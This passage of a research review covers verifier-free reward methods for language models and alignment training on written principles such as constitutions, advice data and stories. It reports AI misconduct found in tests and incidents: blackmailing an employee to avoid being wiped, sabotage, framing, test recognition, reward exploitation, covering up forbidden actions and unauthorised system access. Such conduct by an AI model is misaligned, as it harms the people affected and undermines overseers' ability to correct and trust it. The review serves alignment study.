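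Fixed labels seem to be much safer, even when many are wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to 70% of the training problems with the model's own most common mistake, and Qwen models still improved on maths and science. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. Fixed labels are probably safer partly because a policy can't change them, whereas it can change the result of a vote by giving the same answer every time. Taking the vote once, before training, would remove that shortcut but keep the original mistakes.

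Better preparation also helps. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The model then improved under majority voting. It did not improve when they left the reasoning out of the fine-tuning data. But a developer who has to buy worked solutions first loses much of the saving that made voting attractive.

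He and colleagues think these rewards are safer to use for training on a small set of questions at the time someone wants them answered. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. They also suggest counting the steps before a collapse to quickly estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary RL.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that a model's judgement of its answers does not reliably improve as the answers do. After RL on maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training it directly to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 65.7%, but this training used a verifier.

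### The likelihood of a reference answer

Many datasets contain a good answer to each question but no reasoning, and no program can check whether another answer is equally good. A reference-likelihood reward uses these answers without a verifier. The model writes some reasoning $z$, and the program then measures how probable the reference answer $y^*$ has become:

$$R(z)=f(c_1,\dots,c_T),\qquad c_i=\pi_\theta(y^*_i\mid x,z,y^*_{<i}),$$

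where $f$ combines the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens into one number. The assumption is that good reasoning makes the reference answer easier to predict. This reward is much less sparse than a verifier's, because reasoning that raises the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% earns credit even if the model never writes the correct answer itself. In the RARO experiments, however, a reward of this kind barely helped on the arithmetic puzzle.

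The choice of $f$ matters a great deal. Suppose a reference answer has nine easy tokens, each with probability 0.99, and one hard token with probability 0.05. Useful reasoning raises the hard token's probability to 0.5 but lowers each easy token's to 0.94. The table shows three ways to combine the probabilities. The last weights each token by $-\log$ of the probability it had without reasoning, so hard tokens count most.

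| Method of combining | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mean weighted by difficulty | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The arithmetic mean, which the earlier method RLPR uses, gives the reasoning no credit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Native Reasoning Models* that RLPR's reasoning quickly became short and repetitive. Their own method, Native Reasoning Training (NRT), uses the other two. It subtracts the score the answer gets with no reasoning, sets negative results to zero, and compares attempts within a group as GRPO does.

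They trained three base models on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. The table gives the average scores that they report over nine benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the answers | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| RLPR (arithmetic mean) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| NRT (geometric mean) | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| NRT (weighted by difficulty) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

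For the Llama models, these averages are about two points higher than the mean of the nine scores listed in the paper, but the gaps between methods are similar either way. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% after SFT, 65.0% after RLPR and 76.0% after difficulty-weighted NRT. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, NRT barely helped, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. The comparison with RLPR is fairer than the one with SFT. SFT is a weak baseline because it trained the model to answer without a separate reasoning stage, while NRT allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

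A reference answer is only one way of putting things, so this reward can be biased against correct answers in other words. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a small bonus for departing from the reference. Let $r(y)$ be the average token probability of an answer after the model's reasoning, and let $\Delta=\max(r(y^*)-r(y),0)$ be the amount by which the reference beats the model's own answer. The reward is

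$$(1-w)\,r(y^*)+w\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta\le r(y^*)/\gamma\big],$$

with $w=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$ by default. The bonus applies only when the two answers have similar probabilities, which the researchers take as a sign that they mean the same thing.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning benchmarks, against 50.0 for RLPR and 48.8 for RL with a verifier. On seven broader tests of logic, programming and writing, the averages were 46.5, 37.0 and 35.9. The second set of gains looks impressive, but the bonus can't account for most of it. At the default settings it is at most about a thousandth of the main reward, so it matters only when attempts are nearly tied. The researchers also ran DARL with the bonus switched off:

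| Method | Logic puzzles | HumanEval+ (programming) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| DARL without the bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

On average across these three tests, about two thirds of DARL's lead over RLPR appears without the bonus. Differences between the training runs probably explain that part. The writing gain, however, depends on the bonus, which makes sense because writing tasks have many good answers.

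### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model to label a whole dataset at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assumes that the correct labels fit together better than any others. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

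The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct. Without $I(D)$, the search can give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to label the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, the claim that correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests, and the reverse of each. Marking the first two true and their reverses false fits a single concept that the model already has, so each label helps to predict the rest. The search works like this:

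1. **Start.** The program gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. **Label.** It picks an example and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. **Repair.** It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. **Accept.** It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time. It then returns to step 2.

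The model is then fine-tuned on the finished labels with ordinary supervised learning. The table shows accuracy for Llama models trained on labels from different sources. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and in Alpaca the model picks which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
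| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the last task, five human annotators scored only about 60%, so the model had an ability that their labels couldn't have taught it. ICM's lead over human labels on Alpaca is weaker evidence. Each training label there came from one person and each test label from the majority of four, so ICM may have only avoided individual raters' random errors. If all the raters shared a bias, the test would count answers with that bias as correct.

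Anthropic also tried the method on a production model. The researchers had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for 250,000 episodes of RL. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's reward model, so they don't show that people would like the two assistants equally.

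ICM can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation by treating the search for coherence as a way of staying close to the pretrained model. The search would then favor any more familiar idea of a good poem over an arbitrary preference that is unlikely under that model.

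The more worrying failure is when a method picks up a familiar concept other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute. When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions also lowered accuracy. The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples had the same true label, and when some questions had no objective answer. Combining methods only partly helped.

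### The random-reward test

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on many of the gains in this area. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of increasingly poor rewards and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
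| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about the answer, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the flawed rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

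Part of the explanation is that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

Random rewards should, on average, push every answer up as often as down, so it is less clear why they strengthen a habit at all. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, an update can't raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 90% can never reach that limit, which would be 108%, but a token at 1% soon reaches its limit of 1.2%. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones.

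*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, lists two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that clipping is too weak to matter and that strong models gain for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination by noting that its training problems don't appear in Qwen's listed sources, but the model could still have seen the test problems. Some of the apparent gain may also be recovery from a bad prompt format, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the usual chat template lowers the untrained Qwen model's score.

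Any claim that a new reward works therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards on the same model, and a test released after the model. Switching to another model family isn't enough. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, only 5 billion training tokens apart, responded differently to the same attempts with the same random rewards.

Few papers meet this standard. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the shape of a model's reasoning, using a graph of how its steps connect. On four maths benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 64.5% to 72.2%. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote gave 71.1%, rewarding low uncertainty 71.5%, and rewarding correct answers 71.7%. The four rewards are very different, yet their results are within about a point of one another, most likely because of something they share. The main comparison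 has no random-reward run to test this. Majority voting's one success in Rahman and colleagues' study also involved a Qwen model, from the Qwen2.5-Math series. NRT's gains on Llama and Mistral models are more convincing, though a random-reward comparison would help there too. Wen and colleagues ran a related check on ICM and found that its labels worked better than labels with the same number of errors placed at random.

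### Which of these are supervised

Methods that use majority voting or the model's own confidence as the reward are still RL. They remove the need for labels, but the model still has to generate attempts throughout training.

NRT's update combines two terms. The first is an ordinary policy gradient that reinforces useful reasoning. The second raises the probability of the reference answer and amounts to SFT with a weight on each token. With the arithmetic mean, that weight is proportional to the token's probability, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. NRT and DARL remove the need for a verifier, but they still need an expert to supply the reference answers.

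ICM is supervised learning on labels that the model itself assigned. It becomes part of an RL method only when the labels are used to train a reward model, as they were for Claude. The policy can then exploit that reward model's mistakes, as with any other reward model.

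## Training on written principles and examples of good conduct

No program can check whether a model is being honest, and people who rate its answers often reward agreement over truth. Some developers therefore write down the conduct they want and train the model on that text. The text can be a list of principles, documents that explain them, worked examples of advice, or stories about AI systems that behave well. A model can write most of it, which keeps costs low, and a page of principles is much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of ratings. But the method is useful only if the model also behaves better in situations the text doesn't cover.

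### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to discuss anything controversial, because raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the raters' judgements about harm with 16 short principles. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training had two stages, and the first was supervised:

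1. **Answer.** A model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt that invites harm, such as a request to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
2. **Critique.** The program picks a principle at random, and the model criticises its own answer in that light.
3. **Rewrite.** The model revises the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. **Fine-tune.** Ordinary SFT trains a pretrained model on the revisions, along with helpful answers to other requests.

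The researchers used 182,831 of these prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model's judgments replace the human labels for harm only. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model uses a principle to estimate the probability that each is the better one. A reward model is trained on these estimates and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and RL follows as usual.

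When the judge reasoned before choosing between two answers, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% verdict pushes the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers, compared with 0.41 for a 60% verdict, which may explain why the limit helped.

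After the supervised stage, crowdworkers judged the model less harmful than the helpful-only one but more harmful than one trained with human harm labels. After the RL stage, they judged it less harmful than both. However, Bai and colleagues had collected the human labels when raters still favoured evasive answers, and then told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer answers that engaged with the request. The principles suited the test better than the old labels did, which makes the comparison less fair. The mismatch also illustrates an advantage of the method, since rewriting 16 principles takes far less work than collecting new labels.

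The reward model could still be over-optimised. After too much RL, the policy responded too harshly to harmful requests, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic now uses a much more detailed constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), it gives the company's intentions and the reasons for them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on reasons works better than training on good behaviour alone.

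The work began with a failure in Claude 4. In one fictional scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. It sometimes blackmails him. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In their view, when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

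The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented honeypots, similar to those in the test, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about ethics and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved no better in these examples than in the earlier ones, but it explained its ethical reasons more often.

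Finally, they tried a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
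| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice dataset matched the best honeypot dataset with about 1/28 of the text, even though it contained only conversations and the test required the model to act.

Sonnet 4 drafted each piece of advice, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Without this rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. The method resembles self-distillation, with the constitution as the extra information given to the teacher.

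#### Passing the test and passing the audit

The two kinds of training differed more on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Honeypot training can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because it lowers the score on the honeypot test without fixing the broader problem the test was supposed to detect.

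Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on invented honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. However, that experiment used an older version of the audit and only one advice dataset, so it is hard to know how far the result extends.

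### Documents and stories

Training on advice still shows the model how an assistant should respond. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents written like ordinary pretraining text, then gave them a little generic chat training. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behave well. A large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

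A set of about 12,000 stories portrayed good mental health through characters who set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology mattered, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas the question-and-answer form might teach them that an assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

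Later RL could erase these gains. Kutasov and colleagues gave further RL to four versions of a Haiku-class model, the smallest kind of Claude. The versions trained on the constitution kept their lead. But this RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the effects of training on the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, another on documents about AI systems that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

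On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two trained on documents about AI conduct did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI used different documents and a different kind of RL, so its results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, but they do suggest a missing control. If documents about bad conduct can improve behaviour in conversations, part of the benefit may come from making the subject more prominent in the model's training, regardless of what the characters do. Kutasov and colleagues compared their stories with no stories at all, which can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the characters' conduct. On OpenAI's blackmail test, though, the model trained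 on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples, so the characters' conduct may matter in some situations.

### Does alignment training generalise poorly?

Lindsey, writing from inside Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

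This mostly agrees with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. Their honeypot training generalised poorly, so they looked for other methods. They showed that the effects of training on some datasets carry over to some distant tests, which is compatible with most alignment training failing to generalise that far.

Kutasov and colleagues were encouraged by results on production models and hoped that scaling up the same methods would keep working. Lindsey wrote seven months later, after Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His statement is a reason to doubt their hope, but it is a general judgement, and he doesn't single out advice or documents as having failed.

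Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a reward if the later RL tasks encourage it, so a biased reward remains a problem even after training on good text.

### Turning the constitution into a rubric

Another option is to build the principles into the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback. The experiments used the 89 that were most relevant. A judging model scores an answer on each criterion $j$, and the reward is a weighted sum,

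$$r(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,y),$$

where $s_j$ is the score and $w_j$ the weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model rank answers according to the constitution and fitted the sum to its rankings. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with each model acting as its own judge.

Of the three fitted rewards, only Gemma's had a positive weight for sycophancy, against the constitution's instructions. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer can see this bias in the fitted reward and change it, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same bias could be hidden among billions of parameters.

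A sign constraint prevents any undesirable behaviour from getting a positive weight, and an added penalty makes the weight more negative. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of 0.1 and encouragement a weight of 0.3, and a flattering review of a poem scores 2 points higher than an honest one for sycophancy and 1 point higher for encouragement. The flattering review leads by 0.5. If a constraint reduces the sycophancy weight to zero, the flattering review still leads by 0.3 because it is more encouraging. If a penalty lowers the weight to −0.3, the honest review leads by 0.3.

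The researchers tested the penalty by asking models to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The penalty also worked for written arguments, although the training set contained only poems and maths solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the judge sometimes failed to recognise a sycophantic answer. Repeating the analyses with sign constraints gave broadly similar results, so the constraints seem most useful as a safeguard against unnoticed biases.

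A rubric can also block a bias if none of its criteria can express it. When the researchers altered rankings to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained policy. The rubric reward mostly didn't, even without sign constraints, because it had a criterion for whether people were treated differently but none for which group benefited.

These results come from fairly weak optimisation. The researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and used it for supervised fine-tuning, so the policy could not search for answers that fool the judge. RL might find such answers, or shift the policy towards behaviour that the rubric leaves out, as Lamparth and colleagues saw with length penalties.

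### Describing good conduct without acting on it

The main objection to training a model on principles is that it may learn to recite them without changing how it acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

The advice experiment is the best evidence against the strongest version of this objection. The model was trained only to discuss other people's dilemmas, but it then behaved better when it had to act in its own. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models that could recall more of the constitution tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. Many of these models were trained on different numbers of documents, so this doesn't prove that knowledge of the constitution improved their conduct, but it makes it unlikely that the documents taught only recitation.

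Other results show that models can know written principles without acting on them. RL improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values. Models also gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had partly learned the constitution as facts about a character called Claude. OpenAI's models likewise chose better answers to multiple-choice questions without behaving better as agents.

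A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI raises this possibility for training on documents about AI conduct but did not control for it. The models that Kutasov and colleagues tested were less likely to recognise the honeypot scenarios from pretraining, which ended before the scenarios became public, but a model could still notice that a story about Kyle's affair looks staged.

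Behaviour outside such tests gives less reason for confidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models from the following year that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents in experiments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes models' unauthorised access to real computer systems partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for a narrow task. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the models involved had probably received this training. The incidents show that the training was not sufficient, but they can't show how the same models would have behaved without it.
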